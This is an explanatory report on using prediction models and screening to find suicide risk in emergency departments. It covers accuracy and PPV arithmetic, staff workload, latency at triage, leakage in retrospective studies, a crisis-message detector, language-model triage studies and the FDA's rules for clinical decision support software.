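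If an ED has 200 arrivals a day and 8% of them have suicidal thoughts, that is 16 people. A model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, slightly better than Cohen and colleagues measured for theirs, would flag about 13 of them and miss three. It would also flag about 37 of the other 184 patients, so its PPV would be 26%.

Now suppose the model predicts suicide attempts within 30 days, and 0.3% of patients, or three every five days, will make one. With the same sensitivity and specificity, staff would get about one true flag every two days and 40 false flags every day, a PPV of 1.2%. The real rate may be lower than 0.3%. In *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022) found that 0.18% of ED visits at Vanderbilt University Medical Center were followed by a recorded attempt within 30 days, although they could count only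 attempts that Vanderbilt itself had coded.

The hospital can raise the threshold to get fewer false flags. If the scores of cases and non-cases follow bell curves of equal width, a model this good would still find about half of the cases at 95% specificity.

| Target | Sensitivity / specificity | True flags a day | False flags a day | Missed a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts now (8%) | 80% / 80% | 12.8 | 36.8 | 3.2 | 26% |
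| Suicidal thoughts now (8%) | 50% / 95% | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 47% |
| Attempt within 30 days (0.3%) | 80% / 80% | 0.48 | 39.9 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| Attempt within 30 days (0.3%) | 50% / 95% | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0.30 | 2.9% |

The stricter threshold removes three-quarters of the false flags. But it would also raise the number of patients the model misses each year from 44 to 110, out of about 219 who would attempt suicide within 30 days of a visit to this department.

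The *positive likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), makes the same calculation quicker. A flag multiplies the odds that a patient is a case by this ratio, which is 4 at the lower threshold and 10 at the stricter one. At a prevalence of 0.3% the odds are 3 to 997, so a ratio of 10 raises them to only 30 to 997. For half of the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be about 330. A model that found half of the cases could then wrongly flag only about one in 660 patients who are not cases.

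### What 53 studies found

Real models come close to the stricter threshold in the table. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. It included only models that predicted suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, not suicidal thoughts or self-reported self-harm. In the studies that followed a whole group of patients over time, pooled sensitivity was 45% for suicide and 46% for self-harm. Specificity was 95% for both, and the likelihood ratios were just under 10.

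The pooled PPVs were 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. These are much higher than 2.9%, but they are based on rates of 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for self-harm, mostly over follow-up periods much longer than a month. Suicide within a month of an ED visit is much rarer, at about one in 8,400 patients in the 2021 study. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the PPV in that group would be about 0.12%, or one death for every 850 patients flagged. One of the 53 studies tested a model on more than two million records of people who had come to an ED for mental health care. Although this group is at higher risk, the model's PPV for suicide within 90 days was only 0.3%.

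Spittal and colleagues also show how much a study's design affects its results. For self-harm, the pooled AUC was 0.80 in studies that followed whole groups and 0.93 in case-control studies, which compare a selected set of known cases with a selected set of non-cases. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

They conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and no better than the older risk scales. One of their reasons is that the models miss more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves or die. That reason is weaker than it looks, because when a study reported several thresholds, they used the one that flags the top 5% of scores, and a lower threshold would miss fewer people. The low PPV is a stronger reason, because a lower threshold would reduce it further.

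They recommend that every patient treated for self-harm get a needs assessment, treatment for the risk factors that can be changed, and effective aftercare, instead of a prediction. This seems sensible for patients staff already know are at risk, but it doesn't help anyone find the woman with abdominal pain who hasn't mentioned suicide.

### Repeat flags and risks that staff already know about

The number of flags also depends on how often the same people come back. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) applied an existing risk model to a year of mental health visits, 1.4 million in total, at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 4.3 million members. The numbers don't carry over to an ED because these patients were in mental health care, but the pattern of repeat visits is useful.

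With the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores, a median of 162 visits a day would have triggered an alert, with a sensitivity of 41% and a PPV of 6.4% for attempts within 90 days. The median was 14 at the 99th percentile and four at the 99.5th. The typical patient had 11 visits, and counting only each patient's first visit reduced the median at the 95th percentile from 162 alerts a day to two.

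A hospital could therefore greatly reduce its workload by suppressing repeat alerts, but a patient's risk can change between visits. If a model flagged the woman with abdominal pain on all three of her visits this year, staff would have to decide whether an assessment from two months ago was still valid.

Kline-Simon and colleagues add that the extra work depends on how many alerts concern risks that clinicians have already identified, which they did not measure. Two other studies suggest that the number could be large. *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues, 2025) tested a records model on 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 at a children's ED in the northeastern United States. Of the 1,587 patients it flagged, 87% had a diagnosis code for a depressive episode and 41% had a previous suicide attempt on record. At Vanderbilt, Wilimitis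 and colleagues examined patients whose later suicide attempts were predicted by a records model but missed by a questionnaire. Three-quarters of them already had a code for suicidal thoughts or an attempt. Flagging such patients is useful mainly when nobody has had time to read their records.

### Staff time, with and without a model

Someone has to respond to each flag. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) allowed for a 15-minute appointment to evaluate each flagged patient. A psychiatric evaluation in an ED may well take longer.

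The table compares three ways of finding the 16 patients with suicidal thoughts among the day's 200 arrivals. It uses the model with 80% sensitivity and specificity and the 20-second ASQ, which has a published sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 89% in adult medical patients. The figures are based on the assumption that the model and the ASQ make mistakes independently.

| Procedure | Patients found, of 16 | Assessments a day | Staff hours a day |
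|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician assesses everyone the model flags | 13 | 50 | 12.4 |
| A nurse asks everyone the ASQ, and a clinician assesses the positives | 16 | 36 | 10.2 |
| A nurse asks the ASQ only of patients the model flags, and a clinician assesses the positives | 13 | 17 | 4.5 |

Sending flags straight to a clinician is the worst option, because it takes more time than asking everyone and finds fewer patients. Using the model to choose whom to ask saves 5.7 hours a day compared with asking everyone. About four hours of that comes from having fewer false positives to assess, and about 50 minutes from asking fewer questions. The remaining 50 minutes or so is saved because clinicians don't assess the three suicidal patients a day whom the model misses. Asking everyone would find those patients, but would take about an hour and three-quarters of extra staff time for each one found.

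The comparison favours the ASQ, since some patients will hide their suicidal thoughts from a nurse. It also implies that 18% of patients would screen positive, far more than hospitals report. *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting* reports that 2.4% of adults screened positive on the ASQ in the first year of universal screening at a Mississippi medical centre, where most patients came through the ED. At that rate, about five of the 200 arrivals would screen positive, and assessing them would take just over an hour. That workload is light, but 2.4% is below the lowest estimate of suicidal thoughts among adult ED patients that the Catalan team collected. The Mississippi patients may have been at lower risk, or people may be less willing to disclose such thoughts to a busy nurse than to a researcher.

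### Universal screening at Parkland and elsewhere

Parkland Health, a public health system in Dallas, ran the longest test of asking everyone. In February 2015 it began screening all patients for suicide risk, with nurses and other staff using a version of the C-SSRS. *Development and Implementation of a Universal Suicide Risk Screening Program* (Roaten, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 328,064 adult encounters in the first six months. In the ED, 6.3% of screens were positive, compared with 1.6% on inpatient wards and 2.1% in outpatient clinics. At the ED rate, a department with 200 arrivals a day would get about 13 positive screens daily.

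Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) summarises a later study of 5.2 million encounters, from five years before the programme began to five years after. Staff identified suicide risk in 0.7% of encounters before universal screening and 3.5% afterwards. In outpatient settings the share rose from 0.04% to 1.6%.

The increase is large, but it may not all come from screening. Patients who visited often were counted several times, and another psychiatric facility in the area closed in 2018, which sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland. Detection among Spanish-speaking patients stayed below 1%, so a questionnaire can work much worse for some groups than others. These figures count patients identified as at risk, and don't show how many of them were truly at risk or whether fewer people died.

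Parkland's experience weakens the objection that asking everyone is impractical. Roaten and colleagues describe the burden as "not overwhelming". Kimberly Roaten told MDedge that cost and workload had been minimal because Parkland reserves its most expensive resources for the patients at highest risk. MDedge reports that the system completes 40,000 to 50,000 screens a month. Elsewhere, *Evaluation of a Universal Suicide Risk Screening Program* reports 94.56% compliance over nearly 1.3 million encounters at 22 facilities. In the children's ED that Aseltine and colleagues studied, staff screened 88% of patients.

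According to ERcast, a podcast for emergency clinicians, researchers have not clearly shown that screening for suicide risk improves outcomes, and only one of the studies it reviewed involved ED patients. If a hospital rejects a model because nobody has shown that it saves lives, the same objection largely applies to the questionnaire.

### What a false flag can cost the patient

Positive screens also create follow-up work. On the Mississippi hospital's medical units, the nurse responds to a positive screen by notifying the attending doctor, requesting a psychiatric consultation and checking the surroundings for hazards. If the patient reports current thoughts of suicide, someone must also watch them constantly. About 1.4% of adults there reported such thoughts, which would be about three of our 200 arrivals. Watching each for four hours would take about 11 hours of staff time, more than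 all the questions and assessments combined.

For a patient who isn't suicidal, a flag could mean a longer stay, a stranger at the bedside and awkward questions in front of family. Psychiatric Times' *Requiring AI-Driven Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings* (2026), which sets out both sides of a debate among psychiatry residents, lists more serious possible harms, including involuntary hospitalisation, stigma and lost trust. A patient who has been through this may be less honest the next time a nurse asks about suicidal thoughts. The article doesn't estimate how often false flags cause these harms, and a clinician who talks to the patient before acting on a flag should prevent many of them.

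A record of suicidality may also affect the patient after the visit. ERcast mentions possible insurance or financial consequences once a clinician has documented it. If staff enter a code for suicidal thoughts because of a false flag, a risk model that uses medical records could give the patient a higher score next time.

Questionnaires also produce false positives, which can do the same harm. But a patient who answers yes has told someone about a wish to die or a past attempt, so the clinician can begin by asking about that. A patient flagged by a records model may not know why the clinician is asking questions.

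Some false flags are harmless or even useful. A patient who has suicidal thoughts but makes no attempt within 30 days counts as a false flag for a model that predicts attempts, but still needs care. At Vanderbilt, 2.6% of positive C-SSRS screens were followed by a recorded attempt within 30 days, while 16% were followed by a recorded diagnosis of suicidal thoughts.

### Using a model as well as asking

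If a hospital already asks everyone, the relevant figure is how many more patients it would find by adding a model. Wilimitis and colleagues tested this on 120,398 visits to Vanderbilt's EDs, wards and surgical units. Nurses had asked the C-SSRS questions, and Vanderbilt's risk model had calculated a score from the patient's records at the start of each visit. Clinicians did not see the scores. There were 205 recorded suicide attempts within 30 days.

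| Rule for flagging | Attempts found | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive C-SSRS result | 69% | 2.6% |
| Records model, top 5% of scores | 17% | 0.6% |
| C-SSRS answers, weighted statistically, top 5% | 73% | 2.5% |
| Both combined, top 5% | 70–76% | 2.3–2.6% |
| Both combined, top 10% | 78–80% | 1.3–1.4% |

The researchers conclude that combining the C-SSRS answers with the records model outperformed either method alone. The combination had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the C-SSRS answers and 0.73 for the records model. But at the top 5% of risk scores, the records model added almost nothing to the C-SSRS answers.

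The C-SSRS can't be used to pick out a top 10%, because most patients answer no to everything and get the same score. The nearest available cut-off flagged about a quarter of all visits, so the PPV of only 0.5% for the C-SSRS answers alone at the top 10% can't be fairly compared with the combination's much higher PPV. It is more useful to compare the combination with acting on every positive C-SSRS result. By the published percentages, the combination flagged about 6,600 more visits and found 17 to 21 more attempts, or one more for every 300 to 400 extra flags.

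The C-SSRS may also have identified at-risk patients more accurately than these figures suggest. Staff acted on positive results, and if that prevented some patients from attempting suicide, those patients were counted as false positives.

Results for children favour the model. Aseltine and colleagues set their threshold so that the model flagged the same share of patients as screening, 8.1%. Over the following six months to two and a half years, 495 of the patients attempted suicide. The model had flagged 251 of them, and screening, which combined the ASQ with a version of the C-SSRS, had flagged 181. The PPV was 16% for the model and 11% for screening. The model flagged 125 of these patients whom screening missed, and screening flagged 55 whom the model missed. Together they flagged 306 of the 495, or 62%, though a hospital using both would have more patients to follow up.

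The long follow-up probably helped the model, because a history of illness stays relevant for longer than an answer about the past few weeks. The model could also use diagnosis codes from the visit itself, which a triage nurse wouldn't have yet. Aseltine and colleagues found a similar AUC among patients who had visited before universal screening began, so the codes that resulted from screening don't explain the model's advantage. But that check doesn't show how well the model would perform at triage.

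In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, existing screening found 35% of the patients who attempted suicide within 90 days, and staff would have had to evaluate 39 patients for each attempt found. The better of two models would have required 50 evaluations per attempt to find the same share, but the margin of error was wide enough that the model and the screening may be equally efficient. Lowering the model's threshold would raise the share found to 70%, at 123 evaluations per attempt, while the screening had no lower cut-off to use. The screening also flagged none of the patients who died by suicide.

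These findings suggest that a model may be most useful for patients who screen negative, and Wilimitis and colleagues also propose using one this way. When a patient denies suicidal thoughts, their records may still contain a reason to ask again. Where screening is not universal, it makes more sense to run the model first and prompt staff to ask patients with high scores. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* tested this approach in such a setting.

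### When a low PPV is good enough

Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) that critics pay too much attention to PPV. Fazel helped to develop one of the models they defend, but that doesn't weaken the argument. PPV depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged patient. If the next step is cheap, harmless and also helps people who aren't suicidal, a hospital can accept many false flags.

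Ross and colleagues estimated the lowest PPV at which an intervention would be cost-effective in US primary care, meaning that it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of healthy life. A safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which they assumed would reduce suicide attempts by 17%, needed a PPV of 0.8% for attempts. Cognitive behavioural therapy was more effective but cost over ten times as much, and needed a PPV of 1.7%. In our ED, the model's lower threshold has a PPV of 1.2%, which is high enough for the safety plan and calls but not for the therapy. The stricter threshold has a PPV of 2.9%, which is high enough for both.

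The estimate includes the time and money spent on false flags, but not the harm from stigma or an unwanted hospital stay. It also assumes that staff are available. The programme it used as a model made an average of 3.7 calls to each patient, each lasting up to 20 minutes. At that rate, each day's 40 flags would require up to 50 hours of calls.

*Net benefit*, the measure that Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend, makes the trade-off explicit. It subtracts false flags from true flags after reducing each false flag to a fraction of a true one. The fraction depends on *t*, the lowest risk at which the next step would be worthwhile:

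Net benefit = true flags − false flags × t / (1 − t)

For example, if staff would phone 500 patients to reach one who would otherwise attempt suicide, t is 1/500 and each false flag subtracts 1/499 of a true flag. Flagging nobody scores zero. Researchers usually divide the result by the number of patients, but we leave it as true flags a day because that is easier to read. The table uses the 30-day attempt figures for our ED.

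| Most patients staff would accept for each true case | Model, 80% / 80% | Model, 50% / 95% | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 50 | −0.33 | 0.10 | −3.5 |
| 10 | −4.0 | −0.8 | −22 |

If the next step is a 20-second question, staff might accept flagging 2,000 patients for each true case, and the best policy is to ask everyone. If it is a phone call and they would accept 500, the model with the lower threshold is best. For a psychiatric evaluation they might accept only 50, and the higher threshold is best. For a step as serious as an involuntary hold, both versions of the model do worse than flagging nobody.

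Reaching a patient doesn't always prevent an attempt, and staff should account for this when choosing *t*. If the phone calls reduce attempts by 17%, a model with a PPV of 1.2% would have to flag about 500 patients to prevent one attempt.

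## Producing a result while the patient is still in the department

A hospital can phone a flagged patient the next day, but a flag meant to change the visit has to arrive before staff make the decision it concerns. *Latency* is the total time needed to produce the input, send it to the software, run the model, display the result and have a clinician read it. Papers that report a speed usually give only the model's processing time, which tends to be one of the shortest parts.

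### A time budget for triage

Suppose the triage nurse has five minutes with the woman with abdominal pain and needs to know by the end of the fourth minute whether to ask about suicide. That leaves one minute to ask the four ASQ questions and respond if she answers yes. The table compares four kinds of model, with times in seconds from the start of the assessment.

| Stage | Medical records | Voice during triage | Nurse's triage note | Seven-minute interview |
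|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input exists | 0 | 180 | 240 | 420 |
| Reaches the software | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Processing | 1 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Display | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reading | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 212 | 258 | 452 |

The seven minutes is the average length of Cohen and colleagues' interviews. The 15 seconds comes from *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health* (2026), which reports that, in a test on 22 sessions, its software took less than 15 seconds to analyse the video, sound and words of a recorded session. The other figures are assumptions, including that the voice model needs a minute of the patient's speech and that she talks for a third of the time. A hospital should replace them with its own measurements.

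Only the first two models meet the 240-second deadline, and the voice model has just 28 seconds to spare. The model that reads the triage note misses it by 18 seconds. Processing takes only one second, so a faster computer wouldn't help. The nurse could save the note earlier, but it would contain less information.

The software's schedule can matter more than anything in the table. If it collects new data every ten minutes, a patient's data will wait five minutes on average before processing starts. With that delay, the records model would miss the deadline for more than 60% of patients.

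There is more time later in the visit. A seven-minute interview fits into the wait for a psychiatric consultation, and a result meant to inform discharge isn't needed until the patient is about to leave. Developers should therefore state which decision the result is meant to inform. This intended use can also affect whether the software is legally a medical device. In a test, any flag that arrives after that decision should count as a miss.

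### Records that arrive too late

The records model is fast because it uses old information, but it has much less information about the current visit. Doctors often finish their notes after the patient has left, and hospitals usually assign the final diagnosis codes even later. Records from other hospitals may arrive late or not at all, and insurance claims can take weeks. If the woman hurt herself last week and was treated across town, the most important fact about her may be in an unprocessed claim.

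This problem is easy to miss in a retrospective study. A research database often stores each visit as one row, which includes both the arrival time and the final diagnosis code. If researchers use the whole row to test how a model performs at arrival, they give it a code that hadn't yet been assigned when the patient arrived.

Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, class this as leakage, along with the use of test results the laboratory had not yet reported and notes staff wrote later. Their remedy is to reconstruct what was visible at the moment of each prediction. For a blood test, this requires the time the result appeared, which may be hours after a nurse took the sample. It also requires old versions of the record, because if somebody corrected a value the next day, the model should get the uncorrected one.

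Many hospitals don't keep enough history to do this for every field. One alternative is to use only information from before the visit, as Vanderbilt's model does when it calculates a score at check-in. Another is *silent running*, in which the model scores patients in real time but clinicians don't see its output. Yang and colleagues recommend it for measuring latency, missing data and the share of patients who get a score. A code entered late can't improve the results of a silent run, as long as researchers save each score when the model produces it and don't recalculate it later.

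### Recording speech in an emergency department

A voice model can't run until the patient has said enough, and some patients say very little. A person who is unconscious or refuses to talk provides no sample. Among patients who have harmed themselves, these may be the ones staff worry about most.

Alcohol and sedatives can slow and slur speech, and someone in severe pain may talk in short bursts with long gaps. These changes can mislead voice models because they overlap with the slow, flat speech the models associate with depression. The software also has to separate the patient's voice from the nurse's and, in a curtained bay, from the voice of the patient in the next bay. Monitors sound alarms, staff interrupt, and someone may have to ask for permission to record, all within the same five minutes.

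Unusable recordings reduce the number of patients a model can detect. If 30% of recordings fail and the model has a sensitivity of 80% on the rest, it will detect 56% of cases, assuming recordings fail equally often for patients with and without the condition. A study that drops the failed recordings before calculating accuracy would still report 80%. A hospital should ask how many patients the researchers could not record, and what the software displays when a recording is poor. "No result" is safer than a low score, which a nurse might take as reassurance.

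### How long the models take

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, measured how quickly language models could assign triage levels to patients at a large children's hospital. They further trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on about 117,000 of the hospital's triage records. The trained versions took 0.15 to 0.28 seconds per patient on the hospital's own graphics processors. The best version's level differed from the nurse's for 26% of 353 test patients. GPT-4o, an older and much larger commercial model, took about six seconds per patient, and its level differed from the nurse's for 57%.

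Larger models and more elaborate methods were slower without being more accurate. Some of the downloadable models took up to a minute per patient. Taking a majority vote across several copies of the trained model took between 21 and 56 seconds, and the resulting triage level differed from the nurses' more often. Adding lookups in the triage handbook raised the trained model's time to almost 13 seconds, and its level differed from the nurses' for 66% of patients. BERT, an older type of language model, took six thousandths of a second after training on the same task, and its level differed for 29%, so a hospital may not need a modern chatbot-style model for this kind of job.

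The fastest times should be treated with caution because the trained model worked from a tidy summary of each case, and the published time probably doesn't include writing that summary. Without the vital signs or the examination findings, the same model took almost nine seconds, for no obvious reason, though that would still be fast enough for triage. A bigger limitation is that the study excluded visits mainly for mental health problems, because those children follow a different triage pathway. The study shows that a language model can respond quickly enough, but not that it can recognise distress.

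Computing capacity shouldn't be a problem either. In a department with 200 arrivals a day, a model that takes 0.2 seconds per patient would run for 40 seconds a day, and one that takes a minute would run for three hours and 20 minutes. The slower model could keep up on average, but if ten patients arrived together and the computer processed them one at a time, the last result would take ten minutes.

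Aljohani and colleagues ran the models locally partly for privacy, since the triage notes did not have to go to an outside company. A local model also changes only when the hospital changes it, but the hospital has to maintain the hardware and have someone available when it fails at night.

The software also needs a live connection to the electronic record. It has to detect that a patient has arrived, fetch the right fields and put the result where the nurse is already looking. If nurses have to open another program, the ten seconds allowed for reading will be far too short. *A Clinician's Guide to Running Custom Machine-Learning Models* (Ryu, Ayanian and colleagues, 2023) describes making such a connection at the Mayo Clinic for a model that predicts which ED patients will need admission. The model was already trained and validated, but the team still had to solve several engineering problems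 with specialists from across the institution. A developer without access to a hospital's record system can't do this work alone.

### Language models that decide too early

A model can also answer before it has used the information it needs. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on triage conversations between a nurse and a patient. Other language models generated 425 of these from real ED records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Each model assigned a triage level at five points in the conversation, the first after four turns, when the patient had already given the main complaint.

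The researchers measured agreement with the correct level using *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The six models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on completed records. They all scored lower on the generated conversations at every point, and seeing the remaining turns did not significantly improve their scores.

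In another test, each model could choose when to answer. Most answered a quarter or half of the way through the turns that followed the main complaint. Three emergency clinicians tended to wait longer when given 50 of the same generated conversations. The clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians reached the right level from the same text, so missing information doesn't explain the models' low scores.

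The models seem to have relied almost entirely on the opening of the conversation. Deleting the first four turns changed their performance at later points too, whereas deleting a block of later turns made almost no difference. Yet two of the models could list warning signs from the later turns when asked. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation continued. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning modes did not fix the problem.

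The woman with abdominal pain will start with the pain, and if she mentions suicide at all, it will probably be near the end. A model with this weakness might give nearly the same answer whether she mentions it or not. The study measured general urgency, not suicide risk, and newer models may do better than the ones it tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. A hospital can test a tool for this weakness by giving it the same conversation with and without a late disclosure and comparing the results.

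### Lead time over clinicians

A result can arrive before the deadline and still be too late to help, if staff have already noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues propose a way to measure a model's *lead time*:

Lead time = time of clinical recognition − time the score first crosses the threshold

Nobody can observe the moment when a clinician first suspects something, so researchers have to choose a recorded event to stand for it. For suicide risk, this could be the first note that mentions suicidal thoughts or the first request for a psychiatric consultation. The choice affects the result. If a nurse writes the note at 19:30 and a doctor requests the consultation at 19:50, a flag at 19:40 is ten minutes later than the note but ten minutes earlier than the request. Yang and colleagues advise researchers to choose the event in advance and then repeat the analysis with other plausible events.

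A positive lead time may mean that the model recognised a problem before staff did, or that it predicted one before there was enough evidence to recognise it. To tell these abilities apart, reviewers look at the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened later, and judge whether the evidence was sufficient. Suppose they find the 18:20 record insufficient and the 18:40 record sufficient, and staff recognised the problem at 19:30. A flag at 19:00 is then evidence that the model recognised the problem half an hour before staff did. A flag at 18:10 is a prediction, and one at 18:30 could be either.

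Yang and colleagues did not test this proposal on patient data, but they show that the problem behind it is real, using research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An early sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic record software, had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers removed the predictions made after staff had begun to plan treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, so much of the model's apparent accuracy came from what staff were already doing. In a similar check of an updated version, which used a different event to mark when staff recognized sepsis, the AUC fell only slightly, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

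A suicide risk model could fail in the same way if it relied on a request for a psychiatric consultation. But this would not be leakage, because the request exists when the model runs.

If the woman with abdominal pain goes home without anyone recognising her distress, lead time can't be calculated because there is no time of recognition to compare with the model's flag. An average lead time would therefore leave out the patients the model is supposed to find. For them, researchers should report how many the model flagged before they left. The measurements also have to be made with the model's flags hidden from staff, because a visible flag could itself prompt them to recognise the distress.

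### A crisis-message detector that met its deadline

Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, ran a live system that did produce results in time. Its patients could message their care team in an app, and messages from people in crisis arrived among questions about appointments and medication. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector that the company built to find these crisis messages by looking for signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-injury and domestic violence.

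The technology was simple. A filter first discarded every message that contained none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A statistical model, trained on just 1,202 labelled messages, then gave each remaining message a probability of being a crisis, based on its words and on phrases of up to five words. Every ten minutes, a script collected the new messages and posted the likely crises to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat program. Each post contained the message, the time the patient had sent it and a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist read it and pressed a button to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. Support staff still read the messages that the detector had not flagged.

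In October 2022 the detector processed 102,471 patient messages, of which about one in 180 was a crisis. It had an AUC of 0.98, a sensitivity of 97.5% and a PPV of 66%. That works out at roughly 26 flags a day, about 17 of them correct. Much of the detector's performance came from its word filter, which removed some 90% of messages before they reached the model. The published specificity of 97% seems to apply only to the remaining messages, because if it applied to all of them, the PPV would have been about 15%.

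The reported sensitivity may be too high, because the researchers counted a missed crisis only if other staff later reported it. The paper also gives two different counts of the crisis messages that the filter blocked, four in its error analysis and 28 in a table. If 28 is correct, the overall sensitivity was about 93%.

The daily median time between a patient sending a message and it appearing in Slack was 8 to 11 minutes, and specialists then reviewed it in a minute or less. The total was 8 to 13 minutes, compared with more than nine hours before the detector was introduced. A message sent at a random moment would wait five minutes on average for the next run of the script, so the schedule probably accounts for about half of the remaining delay. Running the script every minute would have removed most of that wait without changing the model.

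The before-and-after comparison is rough. The nine-hour figure is an average for chat messages from an internal analysis, while the new figures are medians, which a few very slow replies hardly affect. The response time also covers only the period until a specialist marked the message, not until someone reached the patient. These differences are unlikely to explain a fall from nine hours to about ten minutes, but the study did not measure whether faster responses reduced suicide attempts or hospital visits.

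The detector had done much worse in an earlier test on stored messages, with an AUC of 0.82 and a specificity of 12%. To find enough crises, the researchers had included many messages from the week before a known crisis, and even the harmless ones were hard to classify. A retrospective test can therefore underestimate a model's performance as well as overestimate it.

Early on, the developers also asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would accept to avoid missing one crisis, and the group settled on 20. Swaminathan says in Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) that a model's users, not its developers, should choose its threshold.

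Cerebral announced in *Leveraging Data Science for Rapid Response to Mental Health Crises* that it had launched the detector at scale after a week-long pilot and planned similar tools for medication concerns and scheduling. It is unclear whether the detector is still running. Cerebral's research page lists several white papers and principles for using AI, but not the detector. In November 2024 the company signed a non-prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) after an investigation into its prescribing of controlled drugs. David Mou, its chief executive and one of the detector's developers, has since left and co-founded a company that works on mental health triage, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Cerebral CEO exits*. Cerebral is still in business, and bought an app for people with ADHD in March 2026 (Pennic, 2026, *Cerebral Acquires Cognitive Behavioral Therapy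 App Inflow to Expand ADHD Treatment*).

### Why typed messages are easier

Cerebral's detector had several advantages that an ED tool would lack. It read typed messages, which are complete when the patient sends them and have no background noise or doubt about who is speaking. Many of the patients were also asking for help, in phrases such as "I want to end it now", while the woman with abdominal pain has said nothing like that. Cerebral owned its record system, so it could connect the detector without an outside supplier. It also had a crisis team ready to respond to flags, whereas a triage nurse has other work to do and a queue at the desk.

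The deadlines were different too. Ten minutes was an improvement on nine hours, but it is twice the length of the whole ED triage assessment in our example. It would still be fast enough for a patient waiting for blood tests.

Crisis Text Line, where volunteers answer people in distress by text message, has used the same advantages. Its model moves high-risk messages to the front of the queue. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a fall in the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. The organisation's *Detecting Crisis* describes a message about an overdose that arrived on an unusually busy evening in 2017. The model put it first, and a counsellor replied within 20 seconds.

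Newer systems use language models, but they don't always give a result during the conversation. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a model reads the whole transcript of a patient's conversation with a mental health chatbot only after it ends, and a clinician then assesses anyone it flags. A filter from the health technology company Verily checks individual messages instead. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that it had a sensitivity and specificity of 99% on 1,800 simulated messages. On 794 messages from another dataset, sensitivity was still 98% but specificity fell to 86%, so false flags could be much more common in a new setting.

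An ED could get some of these advantages by asking patients to type on a tablet in the waiting room. This would avoid the noise and give the software a complete text before triage. But the hospital could put the four ASQ questions on the same tablet and get the answers immediately, without a model.

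## Whether the software counts as a medical device

Even an accurate, fast model can be unlawful to sell for use on patients. If it legally counts as a medical device, the developer usually has to satisfy a regulator, or an independent body that checks devices, before a hospital can use it. Whether it counts depends heavily on its *intended use*, meaning what the developer says the software is for, so the same model can be a device in one product and not in another.

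In the United States, software is probably a medical device if it analyses a patient's voice or supports decisions that staff must make within minutes. A voice-based distress classifier used at triage would do both.

### Four criteria for exemption in the US

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some *clinical decision support*, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these criteria:

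1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements of the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
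4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows developers which products the FDA intends to regulate.

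The main change concerns the third criterion. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or instruction still fails it. But if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to use *enforcement discretion*, meaning that it will not enforce the device rules. This matters for risk models, which usually produce a single score. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that under the 2022 guidance, software giving a risk score for a specific disease or condition failed the third criterion. A hospital using such a model would now be relying on a policy rather than a legal exemption, and the paper adds that the FDA can withdraw its discretion later.

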